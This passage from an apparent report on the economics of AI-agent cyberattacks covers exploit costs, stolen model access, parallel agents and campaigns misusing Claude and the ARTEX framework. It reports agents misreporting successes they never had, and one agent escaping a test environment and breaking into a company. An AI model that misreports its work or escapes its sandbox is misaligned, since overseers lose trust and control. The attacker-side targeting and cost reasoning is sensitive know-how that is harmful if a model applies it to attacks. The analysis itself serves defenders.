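| Help Net Security, on TrendAI | Confirmed flaws in WordPress plugins | No | About $20 per flaw | Yes | Neither; checking took 30–60 minutes per flaw |
| Searchlight Cyber | A usable attack on WordPress | No | About $25 for one hunt | Only one hunt | Neither; the researcher spent a day understanding and reporting it |
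| Xiao and colleagues | Working thefts in a simulation | No | $1,738 per success | Yes | Neither |
| *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* | Verified proofs of concept | Yes | $2.77 per CVE | Unclear | The system did both itself |
| *Patch-to-PoC* | Proofs of concept for Linux | Yes | $4.00 or $4.70 per attempt | Yes, but not as cost per success | Neither |
| *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* | Exploits for single packages | No | $0.084 per exploited package | No | Neither |
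| Quantro Security | Verified proofs of concept | Yes | $2.83, median | Apparently not | Neither |

### When somebody has to check the result

Agents often report successes they haven't had. ARTEMIS, for instance, reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had only redirected it to the login page. Paying a person to sort the real exploits from the false ones can easily cost more than running the model.

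If each attempt costs $3 and 10% of attempts produce a real exploit, running the model costs $30 per exploit. Suppose also that only one in four claimed successes is real, and that a person paid $60 an hour takes 45 minutes to check each claim, which costs $45. Checking four claims for every real exploit adds $180, bringing the total to $210.

The general formula, with the cost of setting up the system added, is

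cost per success = a ÷ p + v ÷ q + F ÷ n

Here a is the cost of an attempt, and p is the share of attempts that produce a real exploit. The cost of checking a claim is v, and q is the share of claims that are real. F is the one-off setup cost, and n is the number of exploits the attacker can spread it over. In the example, halving the price of tokens would save only $15 of the $210. Raising the share of claims that are real from a quarter to a half would save $90.

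TrendAI's system tested each suspected flaw automatically, which removed more than 80% of the false positives. Researchers still needed 30 to 60 minutes to check each remaining flaw, which Yu called the main bottleneck. At $60 an hour, this checking adds $30 to $60 per flaw to the $20 cost of running the model. Three eight-hour days of setup by one person cost $1,440, or less than $5 per flaw when spread over 300 flaws.

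A criminal can often skip the checking by trying the exploit. Someone with a list of several thousand order portals like the dental wholesaler's can have the agent run each supposed exploit against one of them. Only the exploits that work give the attacker control, and without the checking the cost falls from $210 back to about $30. At least one group already works without a human check. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that in late 2026 Google's threat analysts found a server with a system that drafts exploits from newly released patches and runs them by itself.

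This shortcut works only if a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A spy who wants one ministry's files can't risk a clumsy attempt, because it might alert the defenders or reveal a zero-day to them. The spy would have to test the exploit on a copy of the ministry's system first. Exploit sellers have to check their exploits too, or buyers won't return. Success must also be easy to recognise. Wiz and Irregular found that when agents had no flag to look for, they exaggerated minor findings and struggled to tell meaningful access from noise.

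Defenders usually can't skip checking whether an exploit works. In October 2026, after patches were released for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, hundreds of proofs of concept that didn't work appeared online, and the security community had to check each one. A false exploit can therefore take an hour of a defender's time, while an opportunistic attacker loses almost nothing.

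### What the same work costs a human

The cost comparison with humans depends heavily on which human price you use. WordPress plugins are a good example because several prices are available for roughly the same product.

Wordfence, a WordPress security company, pays bounties to people who report flaws so that the software's maker can fix them. It has paid $981,251 for 9,727 vulnerabilities in three years, or about $101 each, according to its report *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026). Criminals ask for much more. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0day exploit in a WordPress plugin* (2026) describes a dark-web offer of $5,000 for an exploit that supposedly works on a plugin with more than 200,000 installations. The table's wage figure assumes that a penetration tester needs one eight-hour day to find a flaw.

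| Human price | Amount | Compared with TrendAI's $20 | Compared with $50–80, checking included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bounty | $101 | 5 times | 1.3 to 2 times |
| One day's wage | $480 | 24 times | 6 to 10 times |
| Dark-web asking price | $5,000 | 250 times | 63 to 100 times |

Wages are the closest measure of the cost of the work, provided someone has timed it. Even then, the hourly rate is debatable. Lin and colleagues compared ARTEMIS with a salary of $60 an hour but paid their own participants $2,000 for about ten hours, or $200 an hour.

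Companies set their own bounties, and hunters who find nothing earn nothing. Bounties also vary widely around the average. One critical flaw earned $2,145, while Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) advertised rewards of up to $31,200. Bounties no longer pay only for human work. In Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports whose finders said they had used AI rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% by April 2026.

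Fortune's figure of nearly $100,000 also seems to consist of bounties. The rewards that Wiz and Irregular list for eight of the ten original incidents add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the flaw that no model could exploit. A penetration tester solved the challenges before the models did. If that work had taken 40 hours at $60 an hour, it would have cost $2,400, which is about 50 times the AI's cost rather than nearly 2,000 times.

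Comparisons with market prices produce the largest ratios. Searchlight Cyber's $25 hunt looks 20,000 times cheaper than the $500,000 it says brokers pay, and 4,200 times cheaper than the $105,000 that a seller wanted for a WordPress exploit in Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). But buyers pay these prices for an exploit that few others have, and the price would probably collapse if many people could make one for $25. Market prices are the right comparison for an attacker who would otherwise have bought the exploit, while wages are the right comparison for one who would have done the work or hired someone. Compared with wages, the better-documented studies suggest that AI cuts the cost by between a quarter and a factor of 50, before counting the labour that they leave out.

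### Whether the price is falling

The price of a fixed task is falling. Fang and colleagues' agent used about 350,000 tokens per attempt, most of them at $10 per million. In AISI's long runs with Claude Opus 4.6, tokens cost an average of 85 cents per million. At that rate, the same attempt would cost about 30 cents. The comparison is rough because providers discount text that a model has recently processed, which lowers the cost of long runs most.

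Newer models also use fewer tokens per exploit. Xiao and colleagues found that the median for a successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude, so an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits from the same computing budget as six months earlier. Those measurements end with Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, so the case for falling costs in 2026 depends more on token prices.

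Spending per attempt has hardly changed, however. It was $3.52 and $4.39 in the two GPT-4 studies of 2024, and $4.00 to $4.70 in *Patch-to-PoC* in February 2026. Over that time, researchers moved from flaws mostly in web applications to flaws in the Linux kernel, using the savings for longer runs and harder targets. The highest bills have grown, and taking over AISI's hardened cyber range with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168.

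In late 2026, an attacker can get what GPT-4 could do in 2024 for a fraction of the price. An attacker who always wants the best available result may well spend more per attempt than in 2024, but will get into systems that GPT-4 couldn't have broken into.

### Attackers who don't pay the bill

All these prices are for attackers who pay for the model, but many don't. In November 2026 Google described a growing trade in stolen access to AI models, which it calls LLMjacking. Thieves break into a company's cloud account or find one of its API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the company's expense. They then run models themselves or pass the access to resellers.

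Resellers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's account of Google's findings. The upper end is well above AISI's average of 85 cents, though some of the models come with their safeguards already broken. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that another service, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so the discount is between 40% and 76%. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times story, mentions discounts of up to 97%.

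Stolen access at 97% off cuts the cost of the $3 attempt to 9 cents and the $30 exploit to 90 cents. If a person has to check the agent's claims, the total falls only from $210 to about $181. So stolen access is worth most to attackers who can skip the checking, and these are the same people who attack many interchangeable targets.

Victims' bills show how much computing a thief can use before anyone notices. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst. One supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. That would pay for more than 300,000 attempts at $3 each. The thieves in these cases were mostly reselling access, so the 300,000 figure is an estimate of what was possible rather than a count of actual attacks.

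An attacker using stolen API keys doesn't pay for computing, so they have no financial reason to stop an attempt when the cost per success starts to rise, as a paying attacker would. They can let agents run for as long as the keys work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys to keep up a campaign against several victims.

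The supply is unreliable, though. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the theft and cancelled their keys, and some sellers promise free replacements for blocked accounts. Demand has also pushed prices up. SecurityBrief reports that Google found average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. Criminals are evidently willing to pay more for access even as the legitimate price of a given task falls.

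## Many agents at once, working without rest

Cheap attempts lead to more attacks only if the attacker has time to carry them out. A human hacker can concentrate on only one network at a time, gives up on stubborn targets and has to sleep. Agents ease these limits because they can get through a single target faster, work on many targets in parallel, and keep trying after a failure.

### Speed, parallel work and persistence

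Speed matters most when defenders are watching. The dental wholesaler's attacker took two days, so an alarm could have helped. An agent that copied the customer records and left within three hours, in the middle of the night, would have finished before anyone read the alarm.

An operator can run many agents at once with hardly any extra staff. A gang that wants to attack 50 firms at the same time needs about 50 hackers, whereas an operator with agents starts 50 copies of one program. Suppose a person needs eight hours for each attempt and works eight hours a day. That person makes one attempt a day. An agent that needs three hours and never stops makes eight, and 50 copies make 400. The copies account for a factor of 50, the 24-hour day for a factor of 3, and speed for a factor of about 2.7. The number of copies is the easiest of these to raise, because the operator only has to pay for more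 computing.

Speed and parallel work let an operator make more attempts, while persistence means making several attempts on one target to improve the chance of getting in. People do this too, but they get bored and their time is expensive. An agent is no more careless on its fiftieth attempt than on its first, and each attempt costs about the same.

### When tokens become the limit

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, published in January 2026, Sean Heelan expects that the number of tokens a group can process over time will replace the number of hackers it employs as the limit on how many exploits it can write and how many networks it can enter. Heelan calls this change "industrialisation" and recommends preparing for it.

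Attackers can industrialise a task only if it meets two conditions. First, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which requires an environment to work in, suitable tools and a model good enough to learn from each result. Second, the agent must be able to check its solution quickly, accurately and without human help.

Writing exploits meets both conditions. The attacker can run a copy of the target software on their own machine, and a finished exploit either lets its user do something forbidden or it doesn't. Heelan tested this on QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to exploit a flaw with no public exploit, in six scenarios with different protections and goals. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens. A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

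The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits and solved most of the challenges in less than an hour. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150. As the challenges got harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by spending more, and he reached the limit of his budget before he reached the limit of the models' abilities.

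QuickJS is an easier target than the software most people use. It has about a tenth as much code as the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox, and the agents got past its protections through gaps that human exploit writers already use. Heelan therefore did not claim that the same approach would work on a browser. Three months later, Claude Mythos's exploits for every major operating system removed much of the doubt about larger targets.

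Other steps of an attack are harder to industrialise because an agent can't rehearse them. It has to search for a way forward inside the target's real network, where one wrong action can reveal it and end the operation. Heelan puts four tasks in this group: breaking in, moving from machine to machine, keeping access, and taking data out. The table adds making money, and its entries on checking are rough judgements.

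| Step | Can the agent rehearse on a copy? | Can it check success without a person? | Can one mistake end the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Yes | Usually | No |
| Writing an exploit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breaking in | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Moving through the network and keeping access | Partly | Usually | Yes |
| Taking data out | Hardly | Partly, since somebody has to judge its value | Yes |
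| Getting paid | No | Sometimes | Yes |

Heelan compares these tasks to the work of site reliability engineers, who keep companies' live systems running. These engineers can't experiment freely either, because a bad experiment might delete the main database. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated this job. Heelan suggested that if companies succeeded in selling agents for it, that would be a sign that hackers could also automate their work inside networks.

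A criminal with a long list of order portals, any of which would do, loses only one target by making a mistake. Breaking in then comes close to meeting Heelan's conditions, because the search can run across many targets instead of within one.

### How far repeated tries go

If a single try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

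1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 tries, because the probability of failing all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. At $3 a try, all 50 would cost $150.

The GPT-4 experiment by Fang, Bindu and colleagues allows a rough check of the formula. A single try worked 40% of the time, so five tries should have been enough to exploit 92% of the flaws. The agent exploited 13 of 15, or 87%. That is close, but the experiment can't show whether the agent was unlucky with the other two flaws or would never have exploited them.

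The difference matters a great deal over 50 tries. A 5% average can mean that every target gives way 5% of the time. It can also mean that most targets never give way and a few do so fairly often. If a share r of the targets is within reach and the average success rate on the first try is p, the share of all targets that the agent gets into after k tries is

r × (1 − (1 − p ÷ r)^k)

This can never exceed r. The table compares three groups of targets that look the same to an attacker who tries each of them once.

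| Group of targets | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give way 5% of the time | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| Half never give way, and half do so 10% of the time | 5% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Four in five never give way, and one in five does so 25% of the time | 5% | 15% | 19% | 20% |

In the last group, after ten tries the agent has got into nearly every target it can reach, and the next 40 tries add almost nothing. Real groups of targets probably look more like the second and third rows than the first, because some firms have installed the patch and others haven't.

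Persistence can fail even for an attacker who succeeds elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who stole the production keys of a company that sells AI services. The criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. Runs of the same model tend to miss the same things, so a second model may help more than another run of the first. In Heelan's experiment, GPT-5.2 solved both scenarios that Opus 4.5 had failed. An agent can also do better than the formula predicts if it keeps notes, since each failure then rules something out. And an agent that checks a target every day will notice if somebody publishes a new flaw or an employee changes a setting, so it may be able to break in next month even if it can't today.

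### Why unreliable agents are still useful to attackers

The argument that low reliability hardly matters to attackers rests on the low cost of their failures. An attacker whose agent fails 95% of the time pays mainly for the computing, whereas a company whose bookkeeping agent got 95% of the accounts wrong would have to pay for the mistakes, and so wouldn't keep it.

An attempt is worth making if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. If an attempt costs $3 and a success brings in $1,000, the agent has to succeed only 0.3% of the time to break even. At a 5% success rate, attempts on 1,000 firms would cost $3,000 and bring in $50,000 from 50 successes. Doubling the agent's success rate would double the income, but so would attacking another 1,000 firms for another $3,000.

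Targets that can never be breached are much less of a problem for an attacker who spreads attempts across many firms. One attempt at each of 1,000 firms produces 50 successes on average in all three rows of the table. In the third row, a second attempt at the 950 firms that weren't breached would produce only about 38 more, so the attacker does better to try new firms while any remain.

The argument assumes that failed attempts cost the attacker little, but detection can raise that cost. It also assumes that the success rate covers the whole attack chain, since an agent that gets into 5% of firms but never turns the access into money earns nothing, however many firms it attacks.

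### Campaigns that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude, which worked on several targets at once. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

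Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. For example, finding and exploiting a flaw took Claude one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. At those ratios, one person could supervise about 18 to 30 agents without delaying any of them.

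The real number was probably lower, because Claude often reported successes it hadn't had. It said it had obtained passwords, but they didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

By the following summer, many kinds of attackers were working in a similar way. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cyber operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes breaches that took two to three hours and individual operators who handled dozens of victims at once.

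One of them appeared to belong to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. This attacker broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work. The theft from the 200 customers is weaker evidence of parallel attacks than 200 separate break-ins would be, because all their data came from one provider. Criminals already used suppliers to reach many victims before they had AI, and the agents mainly saved the labour of finding and extracting the data.

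Other cases are closer to 50 copies attacking 50 firms. The criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using one method with small adjustments for each company. A fixed script couldn't have made those adjustments, and a person would have struggled to make them so quickly. The politically motivated hacker who relied on stolen API keys was a French speaker working alone, who tracked 42 organisations and got into at least 14.

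Two espionage groups used agents mostly for their ability to work without rest. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and had agents search security products and network devices for new flaws around the clock. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The agents tested their exploits on the group's own copies of the products, as Heelan's conditions require.

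The other group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence gathering, had agents test whether security products recognised its malware, then rewrite and retest it until they no longer did. Heelan had listed keeping access among the tasks that are hard to rehearse, but this group moved part of that task outside the victim's network, where the agents could fail any number of times. Defenders gain time when they learn to recognise a tool, because the attackers have to build another, but agents shorten that delay.

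All of these cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. One person could therefore run a campaign against dozens of organisations without using the strongest models. These cases don't show that attackers prefer weaker models, because Anthropic has put extra safeguards on the stronger ones and some attackers may have tried and failed to use them.

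A broader study suggests that most attackers still use AI mainly for preparation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. The users of 69% of these accounts developed tools such as malware. The users of only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network. This fits Heelan's division between work that agents can rehearse and work that they can't, though some attackers may have used another company's model once inside.

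Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. The rise is hard to interpret, partly because the score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or possible impact. It therefore measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack worked. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have favoured busier attackers.

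In the study, the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The campaign stood out because the group behind it had built software that let agents carry out one step after another without waiting for a person.

### ARTEX

Anthropic can observe only attacks that use its own models, but ARTEX, a free framework, works with models from many companies. A user called Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testers. The operator sets a goal, and agents plan and carry out the steps. Attackers adopted it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Autumn-27 withdrew the code in October, but thousands of people had already copied it.

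The US Federal Bureau of Investigation's alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, issued on 13 November 2026, reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It also warns that small groups can now run several campaigns at once on a scale they couldn't manage before. ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may set off alarms, but the attack can be over before defenders organise a response.

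In a second notice, from 5 December, the FBI says that AI agents quickly alter failed requests and move straight on to new passwords and keys (reported in Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI wants organisations to automate their first response, such as cutting off a stolen account, and have staff review it afterwards.

The largest ARTEX campaign in the alert began with a break-in at ConnectWise, a company that sells software to IT service providers. According to the alert's first version, dated 13 November, the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customer environments. The text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins, which matches Microsoft's account. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security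 company Huntress found at least 162 compromised environments. Relying on the first version of the alert would therefore have meant overestimating the number of confirmed compromised environments by a factor of about 14.

In another campaign, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group then acted inside nine of them. The table compares these campaigns with two that used Claude.

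| Campaign | Organisations attacked | Known successes | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | A handful | Unclear | Anthropic |
| French-speaking hacker, 2026 | 42 | At least 14 | 33% | Anthropic |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | More than 200 | 9 | About 4.5% | Help Net Security |
| ConnectWise customers, 2026 | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7% | iAfrica |

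The two ARTEX campaigns attacked the most organisations and had the lowest known success rates, as expected from the argument about unreliable agents. Vapor Panda is known to have broken into fewer than 5% of its targets, but that was still almost one organisation a day. These rates are rough because some victims may not have noticed a break-in. The ConnectWise attackers also had an advantage over ordinary attackers, because they had already compromised a supplier that all of these customers used.

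Unreliable agents can also fail at the most important step. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) draws on the security company's study of attackers' control panels, ten of which were so badly configured that they exposed their entire databases. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency campaign from one of these panels. The operator set 292 objectives, and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages and produced 230 findings without further instructions, but the campaign earned $0.

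The agents found some serious weaknesses but sometimes mistook a normal server reply for a successful theft. The campaign met Heelan's first condition, because the agents could search without help, but failed the second, because they couldn't reliably tell whether they had stolen anything. Running more of them would have produced more false reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Check Point found large attacks with ARTEX cost only a few hundred dollars, so the failure probably cost the attacker little. A better check on whether money has arrived seems much easier to build than a better hacking agent.

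Nobody knows how many attackers use ARTEX. Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted it, 1,608 of which were live and open to the internet. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 1,465, but about 650 of those had identical set-ups at two hosting locations, which leaves roughly 815 that look distinct. Infosecurity Magazine takes the count as a sign that attackers use ARTEX far more widely than the reported campaigns suggest. But some of the systems must belong to legitimate testers. The software company WorkOS began using ARTEX on its own systems after a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from a test environment and broke into one.

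### The missing comparison with attackers who lack AI

These cases show that agents can attack quickly and in parallel, but they are much weaker evidence of how many additional attacks have taken place. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel operations for its September report and says they aren't typical. Check Point's ten databases came from operators who carelessly left them open, and more careful attackers may get better results.

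Most of the evidence also comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic reports on the misuse of its own products, and has reasons both to show that it catches attackers and to play down the harm. CrowdStrike and Check Point sell protection against the attacks they describe. The FBI has no such interest, but its alert relies partly on published research, and its figure of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles matches Check Point's. The FBI's December notice offers little to check independently, since the bureau did not specify which US agencies the attackers had targeted or who was responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

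The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of the accounts above includes a measured comparison of similar groups with and without agents. Ideally, researchers would count each group's victims per operator per week. South Korean police, for example, arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of which involved ARTEX. That is about 13 organisations per suspect, but the figure means little without knowing how many they would have attacked by hand. ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts before its affiliates used agents.

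Investigators usually fill the gap with a judgement. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* describes an attacker who used commercial AI tools to break into FortiGate firewalls, which are widely used. Arete, which helps victims of attacks, concluded that AI let the attacker work at a scale that would normally take a larger group, but did not replace technical skill. Anthropic likewise writes that campaigns by single operators would previously have required teams. Both judgements are plausible and come from professional investigators, but neither is a measurement.

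The evidence on speed is stronger because it depends less on guessing what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic recorded several operations per second for sustained periods in the 2025 espionage campaign, faster than any person could have typed them. Microsoft observed an ARTEX agent go from searching public code for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes.

Human attention still limits how many attacks an operator can run. Anthropic found that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them, and a person steered Vapor Panda's agents at important moments. If an operator needs an hour to choose and research each victim, 50 agents will spend most of their time idle. Some attackers avoid this by looking for a particular kind of mistake and targeting whichever companies have made it. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million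 Android apps, had software search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside, and used the ones it found to break into the companies concerned.

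## Which targets become worth attacking

An operator whose agents can attack hundreds of organisations in a few weeks can include some that a human hacker would have ignored. Irregular's 2026 essay *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the protection these organisations have had. Few people can carry out a sophisticated attack, and it takes them a long time, so only a limited number of targets face one at any moment. In Irregular's example, a software company with 50 employees runs little risk of an expert break-in, even if its defences are poor, because anyone that skilled has more valuable targets.

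Irregular expects AI to make smaller organisations worth attacking by cutting the cost per target. Its essay includes no count of attacks on such organisations, so the prediction depends on this economic argument.

### Why most people never face a skilled attacker

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research worked out much of the economics before language models existed. In 2010 nearly two billion people used the internet, many of them without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction came to harm each year. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explains this by how the cost of an attack grows with the number of targets. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, an attack is scalable when

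C(2N) < 2 × C(N)

Bulk phishing is scalable because sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million. An attack that needs work on each target is non-scalable, and its cost doubles when the number of targets doubles.

Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost $2,800. The same money would buy an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 targets, and the attacker would have to earn about 900,000 times as much from each target to break even. In an experiment that Herley cites, personalised phishing emails worked 72% of the time and generic ones 16%, but that 4.5-fold improvement is far too small to make up the difference.

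A targeted attacker needs victims who are much richer than average, and must be able to identify them. This rules out nearly everyone, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Targeted attackers also can't earn much by stealing the same things as mass attackers, who push prices down by flooding the market with hijacked computers and stolen passwords. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of using a dog's name to get into a bank account. This works occasionally, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

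Attacks by AI agents are still non-scalable in Herley's sense, because each additional target uses more computing, but they are very cheap for attacks of that type. The table shows how many targets $2,800 would pay for, using the $3 attempt, the $60 hourly wage and the 97% discount on stolen access from the earlier cost examples.

| Method | Cost per target | Targets for $2,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | $0.000008 | 350 million |
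| An hour of minimum-wage work | $7.25 | 386 |
| A penetration tester's eight-hour day | $480 | 5 |
| One attempt by an agent | $3 | 933 |
| One attempt on stolen model access | $0.09 | About 31,000 |

The agent reaches about 160 times as many targets as the penetration tester, though the tester would probably succeed more often. It reaches a tiny fraction of the people that spam does. In a 2010 talk, Herley said of non-scalable attacks that "every attack costs you something," according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. This is still true of agents, but an operator who pays $3 per attempt can afford to be much less selective than one who pays $480.

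Selecting targets is difficult because, as Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) points out, an attacker can't see in advance which ones will be profitable. Suppose one target in 10,000 is profitable, and the attacker needs at least one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Few signs are that informative, so attackers miss most of the profitable targets.

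Cheap attempts make this much easier. At the earlier break-even rate of one success in about 333 attempts, a sign that is 30 times as common among profitable targets as among others is enough. An agent may also find better signs, for instance by reading a company's website and job advertisements before it attacks.

### When little-used software becomes profitable to attack

An attacker who wants to exploit a new flaw also has a cost that doesn't depend on the number of victims, because somebody has to find the flaw and write the exploit. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, include this cost in a simple model of an attack's value:

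value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Suppose a program has 2,000 users and an attacker can make $5 from each, or $10,000 in total. If the exploit costs $25,000 in skilled labour, the attacker loses $15,000. If an agent produces it for $500, the attacker makes $9,500. The break-even number of users, which is the cost of the exploit divided by the profit per victim, falls from 5,000 to 100.

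The model explains why attackers have mostly ignored little-used software, though it tends to be easier to break. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less. Honest researchers have ignored this software too, because small projects rarely pay bounties, so easy flaws remain in it. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to barely maintained web services and the software inside devices. They expect attackers to use these as inconspicuous ways into larger systems.

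In the example, the $5 earned from each victim matters as much as the $500 exploit. If an agent has to spend $3 per victim, say on searching their files, the profit falls to $2 and the break-even number rises from 100 victims to 250. Many uses of a hijacked computer also bring in far less than $5. Herley cites an underground market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines, or 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, a $500 exploit would need between about 2,800 and 5,000 victims to break even. The prices are more than a decade old, but they show that a cheap exploit isn't enough to make a small group of users profitable to attack.

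Carlini's team tried the idea on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of all 200 for $270 and reported vulnerabilities in 54 cases. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, including three of high severity. They reported the flaws to the developers, but only one replied and fixed the problem.

Running the model cost $90 per high-severity flaw, which an attacker could recover by taking 9 cents from each of 1,000 users. But the model could not yet write exploits to test its own claims, so people had to check them. At $45 per check, as in the earlier example, 54 checks would add $2,430 and raise the cost per high-severity flaw to $900. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack was probably not profitable yet, and noted that companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of only $501 for the main type of flaw found.

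Those results describe early 2025. Agents can now write and test exploits, and TrendAI found WordPress flaws for only about $20 each, before human checking. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cautions that a low cost per suspected flaw does not make attacks cheap. Many suspected flaws are of no use to an attacker, and a dependable exploit costs more than the AI model's computing time. The fall from 5,000 users to 100 therefore illustrates how the break-even calculation works, and the real number will vary widely between programs.

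### Attacks that are both broad and deep

Attackers can also make more money by getting more from each victim, but until recently this meant they couldn't attack large numbers of people. A broad attack does the same thing to every victim, so it has to target something nearly everyone has. Ransomware is the standard example, because almost anyone whose files have been encrypted wants them back. In a deep attack, the attacker looks for whatever is most valuable to one particular victim, such as a bank, and needs skilled people to find it.

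Carlini and colleagues argue that language models let an attacker tailor extortion to thousands of people without hiring anyone to read their files. A model can read each victim's messages and documents and work out which ones the victim would pay most to keep private.

The team tested this on about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged as passwords were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 for the whole collection, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The team calculated that the model would be more profitable for a criminal if a password was worth more than 40 cents, or a credit card number more than $4.48. The yield would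 be lower today, because people email passwords much less than they did around 2002.

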